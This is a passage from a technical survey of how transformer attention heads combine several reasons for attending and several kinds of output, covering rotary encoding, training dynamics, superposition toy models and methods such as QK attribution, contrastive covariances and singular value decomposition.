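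So far, a match has had the same score wherever the two tokens are. That changes in models that rotate queries and keys to encode position, a method called rotary position encoding (RoPE). It rotates the numbers in pairs, each by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a rule uses just one of these pairs, its contribution to the score is

s cos(ω(i − j) − φ)

where s is its strength, i − j is the distance between the tokens, ω is how fast the pair rotates per token, and φ is an angle that depends on the head's weights. The contribution is highest when the distance is φ/ω, and again after each full turn.

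For a rule with s = 6 and φ = 0, if the pair rotates by 0.398 radians per token, the score is 6 at distance zero, nearly zero at four tokens, and about −6 at eight. If the pair rotates by only 0.025 radians per token, the score is still about 5.6 at fifteen tokens. Fast pairs are therefore suited to rules about position and slow pairs to rules about content.

One head can learn both distance-independent and distance-dependent matching. Franco and colleagues trained a head with RoPE on three feature pairs that should match at any distance and a fourth whose target score varied with distance. In the trained head, the fourth pair used the rotation that fitted its target, and the other three used slower rotations. The text was only sixteen tokens long, so even moderately slow rotations hardly affected the scores.

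A head can also attend by distance alone, as Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) show in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. Every key points in the same direction before rotation, so a token's content makes no difference, and the query's angle determines which distance gives the best alignment. They found a similar arrangement of queries and keys in a model they had trained to jump back a stated number of steps.

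### How a head's reasons change during training

The toy heads suggest that a head learns its rules one after another. In Franco and colleagues' run with four feature pairs, the head's strongest direction settled on the highest-scoring pair by about step 1,500 of 10,000. The next direction kept moving until about step 4,000, and the others settled after that. The features in the stream also became perpendicular to one another, which reduced the interference between rules. In a language model, every head reads from the same stream, so the features are less free to rearrange around one head.

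These experiments show that ordinary training can put several rules into one head. They don't explain why this would happen in a language model, because the researchers chose the rules and provided only one head to learn them.

Evidence from language models comes mainly from saved checkpoints, and it shows heads changing roles more clearly than accumulating them. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) screened every head in three models of roughly a billion active parameters, at ten points in each model's training. Induction appeared early in all three, but only about a third of the heads that performed it at first still did at the end of training. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to the correct token more than 150 times as much as to a typical other token. By the end of training, those ratios had fallen to 3 and 1.

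Some former induction heads became attention sinks, and removing them no longer hurt the model's induction. Others came to attend to an earlier copy of the current token. The model's induction still depended on these heads, so their new behaviour was related to their old one.

By the end of training, 58% to 81% of the heads in each model counted as first-token heads. In OLMo and OLMoE, this happened long after induction appeared. OLMo had its first three strong induction heads after 23 billion tokens, but it took 264 billion for half of its heads to become first-token heads. This order is consistent with heads learning to match first and acquiring an off state later. But Xu labels each head by its strongest pattern on synthetic sequences, so we can't tell from the labels whether a first-token head also matches something in ordinary text.

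*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks a similar change in function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Many of these heads initially had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but these scores gradually fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Because the change was gradual, some heads presumably performed both functions for a while. But the function-vector score depends on a head's output, so the change may come as much from W_OV as from W_QK.

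Training can also make heads more specialized. Urrutia and colleagues trained a twelve-layer model with one head per layer on two kinds of puzzle. One requires the model to jump back a given number of positions, up to four times, and the other to follow a chain of matching letters. On both, accuracy peaked only after the heads had become purely positional, meaning their attention stays in place when the tokens are shuffled, or purely symbolic, meaning their attention follows the tokens. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) cites work on simplified multi-task models in which different heads align with different tasks during short phases of training.

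These results count against the idea that training always favours mixing, but not against mixing in language models. Twelve heads are plenty for a puzzle with at most four jumps, so there was little need for one head to serve several purposes. A "pure" head is also not necessarily single-purpose here, since a purely symbolic head can match many unrelated symbols.

### Why training would combine unrelated reasons

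The most common explanation is that a model has fewer heads than there are useful ways to attend. Pythia 1B, one of the models Xu examined, has 128 heads, and it is hard to believe that only 128 kinds of attention would help it predict text. Luger and colleagues apply this reasoning to the answer selection head, which picks out answers to multiple-choice questions. They think a whole head is unlikely to be used only for such questions, because these are a small part of the training data, although they tentatively consider this head single-purpose.

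The definition of superposition in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* covers both a shortage of heads and a shortage of dimensions within a head, but the two are different. A model with too few heads could make one head attend for two unrelated reasons even if that head had dimensions to spare, like the invented verb-and-quotation head.

The shortage itself is a conjecture, because nobody has counted the attention behaviours that a language model could use. Adler's theorems and experiments show only that capacity is limited in simplified attention layers. Adler also cites pruning studies in which researchers removed many heads with little loss, and takes this to mean that trained models may have more capacity than they heavily use, which would make a shortage a less convincing explanation. But pruning could remove many rare behaviours while barely raising the average loss,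 and rare behaviours are the ones most likely to share a head.

The other common explanation is that putting several rules in one head saves parameters. A head with d_model at 4,096 and d_head at 128 has about two million weights, while an extra rule in an existing head requires no new ones. Researchers who found several attention patterns in one head of a small four-layer model believe the patterns share a head for this reason, but they didn't test it. Engineers fix the number of heads before training, so sharing a head doesn't make the model smaller. It frees another head for something else, which helps only if heads are scarce.

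Weight decay could favour sharing even without a shortage. By the arithmetic in the previous section, this would happen only when unrelated reasons lead to the same content. If it does, heads with several reasons for attending and one kind of content should be more common than chance would suggest. Nobody has checked this yet.

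## How a head comes to write several kinds of information

The output-value half of a head can hold several unrelated jobs too, and the algebra is similar. W_OV is a sum of simple pieces:

W_OV = Σ_k s_k u_k v_kᵀ

Here v_k is a feature of the attended token, u_k is the direction the head writes in response, and s_k is a number that sets how strongly it writes. When position i gives position j a share A_ij of its attention, the head adds this to the stream at i:

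A_ij Σ_k s_k (v_kᵀ x_j) u_k

Each term reads the amount of v_k at the attended token and writes u_k in proportion. If the token has no v_k, the term contributes nothing. The attended token's features therefore determine which terms contribute, and the head needs no separate mechanism to choose among its kinds of content. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* relies on the same property to decompose a model, since weights have no effect on the output when the direction they read is absent from the input.

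Consider the invented head from earlier in which a verb attends to its subject, and the head writes whether the subject is plural and, separately, whether the text is a legal document. Its matrix could be

W_OV = 3 u₁v₁ᵀ + 3 u₂v₂ᵀ

where v₁ marks a plural noun, v₂ marks a legal term, and u₁ and u₂ are the two directions the head writes. All four are perpendicular unit vectors. The table assumes that the subject gets 0.9 of the attention and that the other tokens have neither feature.

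| Attended subject | Written along u₁ (plural) | Written along u₂ (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 |
| dogs | 2.7 | 0 |
| plaintiff | 0 | 2.7 |
| plaintiffs | 2.7 | 2.7 |

In the last row, the head writes both kinds of information at full strength. They don't compete the way two reasons for attending do when they pick out different tokens and have to split the head's attention.

W_OV, however, has no softmax to suppress weak accidental matches. If v₁ and v₂ had a cosine of 0.3, the head would write 0.81 along the legal direction for the word "dogs", almost a third of what it writes for a real legal term. Any correction has to happen in a later layer.

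The head also adds up what it reads from different tokens. If a verb splits its attention equally between "dogs" and "plaintiff", the head writes 1.35 along each direction, the same as it would write if the verb gave half its attention to "plaintiffs". The output alone doesn't show whether one token had both properties or two tokens had one each.

### Which terms does a head have?

As with W_QK, the same matrix can be written as many different sums. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) make this point about weight matrices in general and use the model's activations to choose among the sums. They train the terms together with a dictionary of features, so each term switches on only when its feature is active. For one layer's output matrix in the language model Qwen-3-8B, they learned 36,864 terms, of which about 32 are active at a typical token.

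Singular value decomposition is simpler and needs no training. It splits a matrix into perpendicular directions, and the nuclear norm is the sum of their strengths. *Beyond Components* applied it to the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small and found directions that push the prediction towards "he" or "she". Each direction stays fixed across texts while its strength varies, like a term in the sum above. Changing only the strength flipped the predicted pronoun every time.

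But a model's features needn't be perpendicular. Franco and colleagues point out that a query-key matrix's singular vectors can align with several features only if those features are nearly perpendicular, and the same geometry applies to W_OV. If a head reads two overlapping features, at least one singular direction will be a blend. *Beyond Components* acknowledges that it has no formal justification for treating each singular direction as a separate function.

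The rank of W_OV limits what its terms can carry, however one chooses them. A head with a d_head of 128 can read about 3% of the dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Several heads may therefore attend by the same rule and each move part of the content. In the model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes, most heads in one layer attend to recent tokens through the same pair of query and key components. The directions those heads read from overlap about as much as random directions would, or slightly less. The paper suggests that this lets the layer move more information than one head could read, though it calls the evidence weak.

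### Polysemantic without superposition

Luger and colleagues argue that a polysemantic neuron differs in an important way from a head with several contents. A neuron writes along a single direction, however many things it responds to. If it fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, later layers receive the same vector, scaled up or down, and need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two. The neuron's polysemanticity is therefore superposition by definition. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write one content along u₁ and an unrelated one along u₂, and a later layer can read either without using other heads' outputs. This means a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition.

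The claim about neurons needs a small qualification, because a neuron's meanings can be separated without other neurons. In January 2024, Anthropic described a neuron that responded to "it's", to "and/", and to phrases such as "many of", in a one-layer model trained to keep most neurons inactive. No other active neuron distinguished the three cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the current token was also in the residual stream. When the team removed the token's direct route to the output in another model, they found a neuron that fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", and the output layer used the difference in strength. Neither model separated the neuron's meanings by direction, which a head can do because it can write in many directions.

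How well a later layer can separate the two kinds of information depends on how much their output directions overlap. If u₁ and u₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a layer that reads along u₁ also picks up 60% of anything the head writes along u₂. The layer can avoid this by reading along a direction perpendicular to u₂, which keeps up to 80% of the strength of what the head writes along u₁. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, that falls to 31%, and noise becomes a bigger problem. If the two directions coincide, later layers can't separate the two kinds of information by direction, just as they can't for a neuron, which has only one output direction.

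Two contents can always be separated this way unless their directions are parallel. When a head has more contents than dimensions, they can't all be separated this way. For example, suppose a head writes three contents in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. To read the first and ignore the other two, a later layer would need a direction perpendicular to both of them, and no direction in the plane is. The head then has superposition in its output. A linear reading can't separate the contents, but an MLP layer might if they rarely occur together, because it can ignore weak signals.

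Overlap on both sides of the matrix can change the intended connections only slightly while creating larger unintended ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) shows that the interference between two terms depends on the overlap of their reading directions multiplied by the overlap of their writing directions. With strengths of 3 and a cosine of 0.3 on each side, the intended connection from v₁ to u₁ rises only from 3 to 3.27. The update notes that interference between weights can be helpful, as it is here. But the connection from v₁ to u₂, which should be zero, gets 0.9 from each term, or 1.8 in total. Checking only the strength of the intended connections would therefore miss most of the damage.

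Luger and colleagues' argument also covers only one head's output, whereas later layers read the whole stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Other parts of the model probably also write along u₁ and u₂. Perpendicular outputs therefore keep one head's contents from being confused with each other, but not with everything else in the stream.

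Luger and colleagues don't know which kind of polysemanticity their clearest example has. This head links the pieces of split years, the pieces of split words, and successive line breaks. Its outputs fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours, as one would expect if it writes them along separate directions. The clusters don't show whether other heads share in those behaviours.

### One attended token, one message

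The attended token determines which kind of information a head writes, while the attending token affects only how much of that information it receives. So a head that attends to the same token for two unrelated reasons must write the same information both times.

Earlier layers can't change this. In a language model, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so x_j is the same whichever later token attends to it. The only exception is when a position attends to itself, because the output-value circuit then reads the attending token.

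The head that completes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" shows the consequence. Elhage and colleagues compare such a head to a function of the form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

where a is the attended word, b is the attending word, and c is the word that the head makes more likely. With a fixed as "keep", the head's effects form a table with a row for each b and a column for each c. Because every entry is the product of a row number and a column number, the table has rank one. The model would ideally raise "in mind" and "at bay" and leave "in bay" and "at mind" alone. That takes rank two, as it did in the "Aunt Mary" grid.

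The damage to the final prediction is smaller than this suggests. In every transformer, the current word also influences the prediction through a path that bypasses the heads, and this path mostly captures which words tend to follow which. As an invented example, suppose this path makes "mind" 50 times as likely as "bay" after "in", and "bay" 100 times as likely as "mind" after "at". Suppose also that "in" and "at" attend to "keep" equally, and that the head then adds 3 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". A logit is the score that the model's final softmax turns into a probability.

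| Text so far | "mind" without the head | "mind" with it | "bay" without the head | "bay" with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2% | 28.9% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| keep … at | 0.01% | 0.17% | 1% | 16.8% |

The head's error is to make "in bay" about 14 times as likely as before. But it doesn't change the ratio of "mind" to "bay" in either row, so the direct path still favours the right word. Elhage and colleagues think the tradeoff is probably good for the model, but they didn't measure the total effect of such errors.

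Larger models have more ways to limit the errors. A second head can take over one of the phrases, which gives the combined table a rank of two. A later MLP layer can also combine the head's message with the current word, making "bay" more likely only if the message came from "keep" and the current word is "at". Elhage and colleagues expected other parts of larger models to hide these errors only partly. A model may therefore make few such mistakes even if the weights of one of its heads, read in isolation, would produce them.

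### Toy models of the limit

Anthropic's May 2023 update investigated what a model does when its heads run into this limit. It trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. These skip-trigrams were "OV-incoherent", meaning that several different tokens attend back to the same token and each needs a different prediction. Examples are "0 … 1 predicts 4" and "0 … 2 predicts 5". One head can't implement both without errors, for the same reason as with "keep".

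When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the model spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition across heads, analogous to features sharing neurons. If they were right, the contents of a head's output-value matrix could be fragments of computations that make sense only when the outputs of several heads are added together. They warned that studying one head alone could be misleading.

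Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* gave a simpler explanation, in which two heads are enough to implement a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss. The first head always attends from the current token to itself and raises the prediction that would be right if 0 had appeared earlier. If 0 is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. If 0 is absent, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of what the first head writes.

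| Context | First head writes | Second head writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 present, current token 1 | Raise 4 | Nothing | Raise 4 |
| 0 absent, current token 1 | Raise 4 | Lower 4 | Nothing |
| 0 present, current token 2 | Raise 5 | Nothing | Raise 5 |
| 0 absent, current token 2 | Raise 5 | Lower 5 | Nothing |

The solution uses the exception for self-attention. The first head always attends for the same reason, to read the current token, but its output-value circuit can write a different prediction for each token, one per skip-trigram. The second head adds the condition that 0 must be present.

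Trained models didn't divide the work this neatly. Instead, each head took a share of the skip-trigrams. But since two heads suffice in principle, having more skip-trigrams than heads doesn't show that the model has too few heads. The researchers said they were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. They had used skip-trigrams to count what the model must store, but the model could compute the same answers from a different set of parts.

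Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, tried to produce superposition from a different pressure. In their task the attending token is always 0, so its identity can't affect the answer. Exactly two earlier tokens come from the set 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, and each of the ten possible pairs has its own arbitrary answer. The task is difficult because what a head should write for one token depends on the other token, which it may not be attending to.

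A model with two five-dimensional heads solved the task perfectly. Each head put nearly all its attention on whichever of the two tokens ranked higher in a fixed order. The order was 2, 3, 4, 1 for the first head and the reverse for the second, so when the two tokens differed, each received one head's attention.

What a head writes reflects its order of preference. Suppose the text contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it raises the answers for 3 with 1, 3 with 3 and 3 with 4, but not the answer for 3 with 2. The second head attends to 4, which it does only when there is no 1, so it raises the answers for 4 with 2, 4 with 3 and 4 with 4. Both heads raise only the answer for 3 with 4.

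The output-value circuit still reads only one token, but during training it adapted to the situations in which the query-key circuit selects that token, so its output carries some information about the rest of the text. Someone who read this W_OV without knowing the order of preference would see four irregular lists of answers and might mistake them for four unrelated kinds of information.

The claim of superposition held up less well. Greenspan and Wynroe had noticed that one head could solve the task if it had at least four dimensions, and a commenter on the post explained how. The head attends equally to both relevant tokens, and each token raises the score of every answer whose pair contains it, by 3 if the pair is that token twice and by 2 otherwise. If the tokens are 3 and 4, the right answer gets an average score of 2, and no other answer gets more than 1.5. If both tokens are 3, the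 right answer gets 3 and the others get at most 2. The matrix needs four dimensions only because it must distinguish four tokens.

On this account, the head stores four things, one for each token, and the ten answers come from adding them up. The commenter concluded that the trained model showed neither superposition nor polysemanticity, because each head did about half of one job. One of the two researchers largely agreed, and accepted that interference between heads isn't enough to establish superposition. The researcher added that two one-dimensional heads could also solve the task, although the simple solution isn't available to them. Larger pairs of heads had room for the simple solution but still learned the reversed orders.

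In January 2024, Anthropic deliberately gave its next model fewer heads than features. The model had to use two heads to reproduce the combined output of five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern and its own output-value matrix. It learned how much of each feature to put into each head, using the same proportions for the attention patterns and the output-value matrices. Plotted with one point for each feature and one axis for each head, these proportions formed a regular arrangement much like the ones in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

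Multiplying out the model's definition shows why the two cases resemble each other. Let m_k be the pair of numbers that gives feature k's share in each head, A^k its attention pattern and W^l the output-value matrix of feature l. Before a final step that sets negative values to zero, the two heads together compute

Σ_k Σ_l (m_k · m_l) A^k W^l x

where x holds the stream vectors at all positions. The terms with k = l are the ones the model should produce. Every other term attends for one feature's reason and writes another feature's content, as the "keep" head does when it raises "in bay". These errors vanish only if the vectors m_k are perpendicular, and five vectors in a plane can't be. If they were evenly spaced and of length one, each feature would also write 0.31 of two other features' contents and −0.81 of the remaining two.

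The arrangement appeared only when the output-value matrices were sparse (mostly zeros). The update doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that sparse matrices write to different parts of the output. A negative error then usually lands where the correct output is zero, and the final step removes it. With dense matrices, the errors overlap the correct output and can't be separated from it. If that is right, a small set of heads can share many contents only when those contents rarely overlap.

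Of the four models, this one most plausibly shows superposition, but it's also the least like a real transformer. It has no queries, keys or softmax, because the researchers supply the attention patterns and the model only mixes them. Its mixtures can include negative attention, which a real head can't produce. *Gated Attention Blocks* proposes a new kind of attention layer that prevents heads' outputs from reinforcing or cancelling one another, but it too has been shown to work only in toy models.

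Evidence from trained language models is indirect. Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version of their 100,000-feature replacement layer in which each feature could use only one head. This version typically needed two to four times as many active features to match the original layer as well as the unrestricted version did, and its features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that real models spread attentional features across heads. Some gap would be expected anyway, because the unrestricted version can do everything the restricted one can. The unrestricted version also combines attention patterns in the same way as the January 2024 model, so it can use negative attention too.

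A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of such a feature in a real language model, and they doubt that the toy models capture anything real heads do. They would prefer to start from a real case where several heads attend between the same tokens and make sense only together, and then build a toy model that reproduces it.

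## Detecting separate reasons for attending

The most direct way to check whether a trained head attends for several reasons is to run the model on ordinary text, record where the head attends, and sort the results. Researchers did this in 2023 with head 1.4 of a small model with four attention layers and no MLP layers. In earlier work on how the model completes Python documentation, this head attended to the last few tokens at some points in a prompt and performed induction at others.

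The researchers took 5,000 samples of web text and code from the model's training data, which gave them about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each attending token. They labelled a row if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of its attention. The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens, followed by attending to the markers at the start and end of a text. Many rows fitted no label. At two kinds of indented line break, about 87% of rows went unlabelled, and the researchers think most of these show a further behaviour, in which the head attends from one indentation to a larger one earlier in the text. The number of behaviours found therefore depends partly on which ones the researchers thought to define.

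They then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. At the position where the head showed each behaviour, they made it attend only to the first token.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top predictions | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

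The same replacement at other positions had little effect, so the model relies on this head in three different situations. But the experiment removes the head's attention regardless of what caused it, so it can't distinguish separate reasons for attending, and the researchers say they made no meaningful progress in understanding how the head implements the behaviours. Attention patterns and the reasons for them needn't correspond one to one. In "ha ha ha", an induction head can attend from the third "ha" to the second, and a previous-token head does the same.

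### Splitting a score into feature pairs

QK attribution gets closer to the cause by splitting a single attention score into contributions from pairs of features. It needs a dictionary of features for the residual stream, usually from an SAE. No dictionary captures the stream completely, so the exact sum has two parts that the earlier formula left out:

x_i = Σ_a f_a(x_i) d_a + m + e_i

Here m is a constant that the SAE adds at every position, and e_i is its reconstruction error at position i. Substituting this decomposition for both tokens in x_iᵀ W_QK x_j and multiplying out gives nine kinds of term, which add up exactly to the score.

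| | Feature of the attended token | Constant | Error at the attended token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature of the attending token** | A readable pair | Same for every attended token | Unexplained |
| **Constant** | A standing preference for some tokens | Same for every attended token | Unexplained |
| **Error at the attending token** | Unexplained | Same for every attended token | Unexplained |

The middle column does not affect where the head attends, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The same property limits what can be learned from the raw scores that *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) adds up across whole models. In one model the totals are negative in almost every layer, but this does not show whether its heads attend strongly. Rotary position encoding complicates the table because it makes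 the constant contribute a different amount at each distance.

Kamath and colleagues choose a head and two tokens, compute all the terms, sort them by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones. They choose the heads by tracing backwards from the model's answer. For each connection between a feature at one token and a feature at a later one, they calculate how much of it each head carried by multiplying the head's attention weight by the strength with which its W_OV links the two features. The search for reasons therefore starts from the output-value half, so it misses reasons that led the head to write something irrelevant to the answer.

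One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the heads that carry the name to the second "Aunt", the attention score combines a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads moves information from the first "Aunt" to the next token, "Sally". Someone classifying heads by their attention patterns would probably call these previous-token heads. But their scores come mainly from a query feature for first names paired with a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", although the researchers left the effect of position for later work.

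The researchers tested the first explanation by changing the "aunt or uncle" features of "Sally" only inside the query-key calculation. When they removed these features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. They had to make this change in between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that later heads make up for any head that stops attending, because freezing the attention of all other heads cut the number of heads they had to change by more than half. Testing one head alone could therefore easily miss a reason that the head uses.

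Attribution explains one score at a time, so a researcher has to repeat it over many texts and group the resulting pairs before saying how many reasons a head has. Kamath and colleagues label each head by its role in the prompt at hand and say they generally don't expect it to be the head's only role. Error terms also limit attribution. Cao and colleagues split the weights of GPT-2 Small into learned components instead of using SAE features, and found the components behind several heads' attention. In a head that attends from a repeated name to its first occurrence, removing a component that responds mainly to "John" greatly weakened the attention between two "John" tokens. But they found no component specific to "Mary", the name the model had to produce in the same prompt, so a reason may go undetected because the dictionary of learned components lacks it.

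Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, make attribution easier by changing the model. They give each connection between two tokens a gate that can set it to exactly zero, then continue training with a penalty on open gates and a limit on how much worse the predictions may get. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Across ten prompts, explaining 90% of an average link between features took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than in the original model, and the calculation took minutes instead of hours.

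For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Features for bracketed tokens drove the queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys. Draye and colleagues say this agrees with Kamath and colleagues' work on a French version of the prompt, but the match is loose because Kamath and colleagues changed the answer by suppressing "opposite" features on the query side. The extra training also lets the model rearrange its attention, so a head with one reason for attending in the sparse model may have had several in the original.

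### Comparing features through the head's weights

A quicker test uses only the weights and needs no particular text. One can multiply each of two features that might attract a head's attention by W_K, then calculate the cosine similarity between the results. If it is near one, any query that attends to one feature also attends to the other. Luger and colleagues did this for both the key and query sides of the answer selection head and found that features nearly perpendicular in the residual stream ended up close together.

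For example, take a stream with three dimensions and a head with two, and let

W_K = [1 1 0; 0 0 1]

The head maps the perpendicular features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to the same vector, (1, 0), so it can't distinguish them. It maps (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1). A reader of the SAE dictionary would see three unrelated features, but the head separates them into only two groups.

The cosines also depend on how the model factors W_QK. Two keys at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of zero. If we triple the first coordinate of every key and divide the first coordinate of every query by three, all attention scores stay the same, but the keys move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. Comparing W_QK d_a and W_QK d_b instead avoids this problem, since the rescaling doesn't change W_QK.

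Interference weights affect both versions. When a layer stores features in superposition, the weights that connect them also overlap, so two features can have a nonzero weight between them that serves no purpose. Suppose a head has 64 genuine rules of strength 6 in a 768-dimensional stream, and all other features point in random directions. The weight between an unrelated query feature and an unrelated key feature is then a sum of 64 accidental products, typically about 0.06 in size. But 25,000 features make 625 million pairs, and the largest accidental weights would be around 0.4. Ranking pairs by weight would mix these with genuine but weak rules.

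In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to check. One network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions and had to output each feature unchanged. When they trained it twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the accidental ones varied independently between runs. In a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them.

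One way to identify a genuine weight is to remove it and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Olah and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding to do for every pair in a large model, and suggest less demanding indicators, such as a weight's average contribution on real inputs or how often it contributes. They describe the work as very preliminary, and their networks contain no attention heads. The problem should still arise in W_QK, because the same arithmetic creates accidental weights there.

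This matters most for features that never occur in the same text. The weight between two such features never affects a prediction, so no training signal corrects it. A head may therefore treat two features alike only because training never required it to distinguish them. Weight-based methods can still find features that matter to attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* used weights to flag features as specialists in the query or key role, then compared each with an ordinary feature active at the same position. In the median comparison, the flagged query features had at least 43 times as much effect on attention, and the flagged key features at least 9 times as much. These results confirm that individual features affect attention, but they don't show how features group into separate reasons for attending.

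### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

With *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a researcher starts from a suspected reason and looks for the directions that carry it. The input is a large set of queries, each with two keys. One key matches the query on the property in question, such as "belongs to the category the prompt asks for", and the other doesn't. Everything else should stay the same. The method averages the matrix q kᵀ over the matched keys, does the same for the mismatched keys, and subtracts:

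ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | mismatch]

Suppose q = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ and k = y₁w₁ + y₂w₂, where each z and y is +1 or −1 at random. If the property is z₁, the matched key has y₁ = z₁ and the mismatched key has y₁ = −z₁, while y₂ is the same for both. Every term with y₂ cancels, leaving ΔC = 2u₁w₁ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, and its singular value decomposition gives the query direction u₁ and the key direction w₁.

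The researchers tested this on the task in which a head must find the token that matches its query on two hidden variables. Each context had sixteen tokens, each carrying one of ten labels, and the head had to report the matching token's label. The method recovered the correct rank for both variables as long as they needed fewer dimensions together than the head had. When the researchers then swapped the recovered parts for both variables between two keys, all the attention moved from the correct token to the other one. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less.

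The recovered ranks were wrong when the variables needed more dimensions than the head had. The method is therefore unreliable in such heads, where one would most expect to find unrelated reasons for attending.

Interventions also matter because the rank of ΔC counts the directions in which queries and keys vary together, and some of these may have no influence on attention. The average difference in score between matched and mismatched keys is the trace of ΔC, which is 2u₁ᵀw₁ in the example. If u₁ and w₁ are perpendicular, ΔC still has rank one, but matching on z₁ doesn't change the score.

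In Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers applied the method to three heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. ΔC had rank one for each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles. Swapping the keys' components along these five directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from an item in the requested category to one in another, so the heads also use something the method didn't capture.

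They also studied heads that answer questions such as "Which box holds the jam?" after a prompt lists nine items and their boxes. These heads use the order of the items, which took two or three dimensions, and the identity of the item, which usually took nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The two parts can therefore be changed separately, but both are clues to the same box, like the two clues in the "Aunt Mary" heads, so they count as one reason for attending under the definition used here.

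Projecting the query onto the two sets of directions also splits each score into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. In an example prompt, the order part gave some weight to a wrong box, a mistake that would be hard to see in the final attention weights. The remainder may reflect other reasons for attending, but the method can't identify them, because a researcher has to choose a property before building the matched and mismatched keys.

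### When singular vectors match features

Singular value decomposition of W_QK itself requires no such guess. It writes the score as

score_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_j)

with perpendicular query directions u_k, perpendicular key directions v_k, and strengths σ_k. If each pair of directions corresponded to a pair of features, one could read a head's rules from this list. *Beyond Components* treats the directions this way when it assigns separate functions to several of them in one head of GPT-2 Small.

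Franco and colleagues worked out when the assumption holds. For a head that should respond to only one feature pair, they prove that training produces a rank-one W_QK. Its query direction is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹ x₁, where x₁ is the query feature and Σ_X is the sum of x xᵀ over all features x that can occur at the attending token. The key direction has the same form. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X⁻¹ only rescales x₁, so the singular vector points exactly along the feature.

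Otherwise, the singular vector points along the part of the feature that distinguishes it from the others. Suppose x₁ = (1, 0) and a second feature is x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X = [1.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64], and Σ_X⁻¹ x₁ points along (0.8, −0.6). This direction has a cosine of 0.8 with x₁ and is perpendicular to x₂, so the head does not respond to x₂. A researcher who treated the singular vector as the feature's direction would be off by about 37 degrees.

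Franco and colleagues used an SAE dictionary to estimate how unevenly features are spread in GPT-2, then gave their toy head features with the same range of unevenness. Even near the top of that range, the average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X, to undo the distortion, improved the match. When there are several feature pairs, a good match also requires the features to be nearly perpendicular and the pairs to differ in strength.

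Nobody knows the true features in language models, so they couldn't check the match directly and tested a consequence of it instead. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms of the sum should account for the attention. For each attended token, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from its score, then counted the fewest terms whose sum reached that difference. One to four terms were typically enough for the heads they examined in Pythia-160M, where the task was to supply the recipient's name at the end of a sentence about one person giving something to another.

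The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values, so they weren't just due to a few dominant directions in W_QK. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same, the contributions no longer concentrated in a few terms. The count of terms needed to reach the total score can still be too low, because negative terms reduce that total. With contributions of 5, 4, −3 and −2, the total is 4, and the first term alone exceeds it. Some heads also spread their scores over many terms, perhaps because they use more features.

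### Tracing the causes on one prompt

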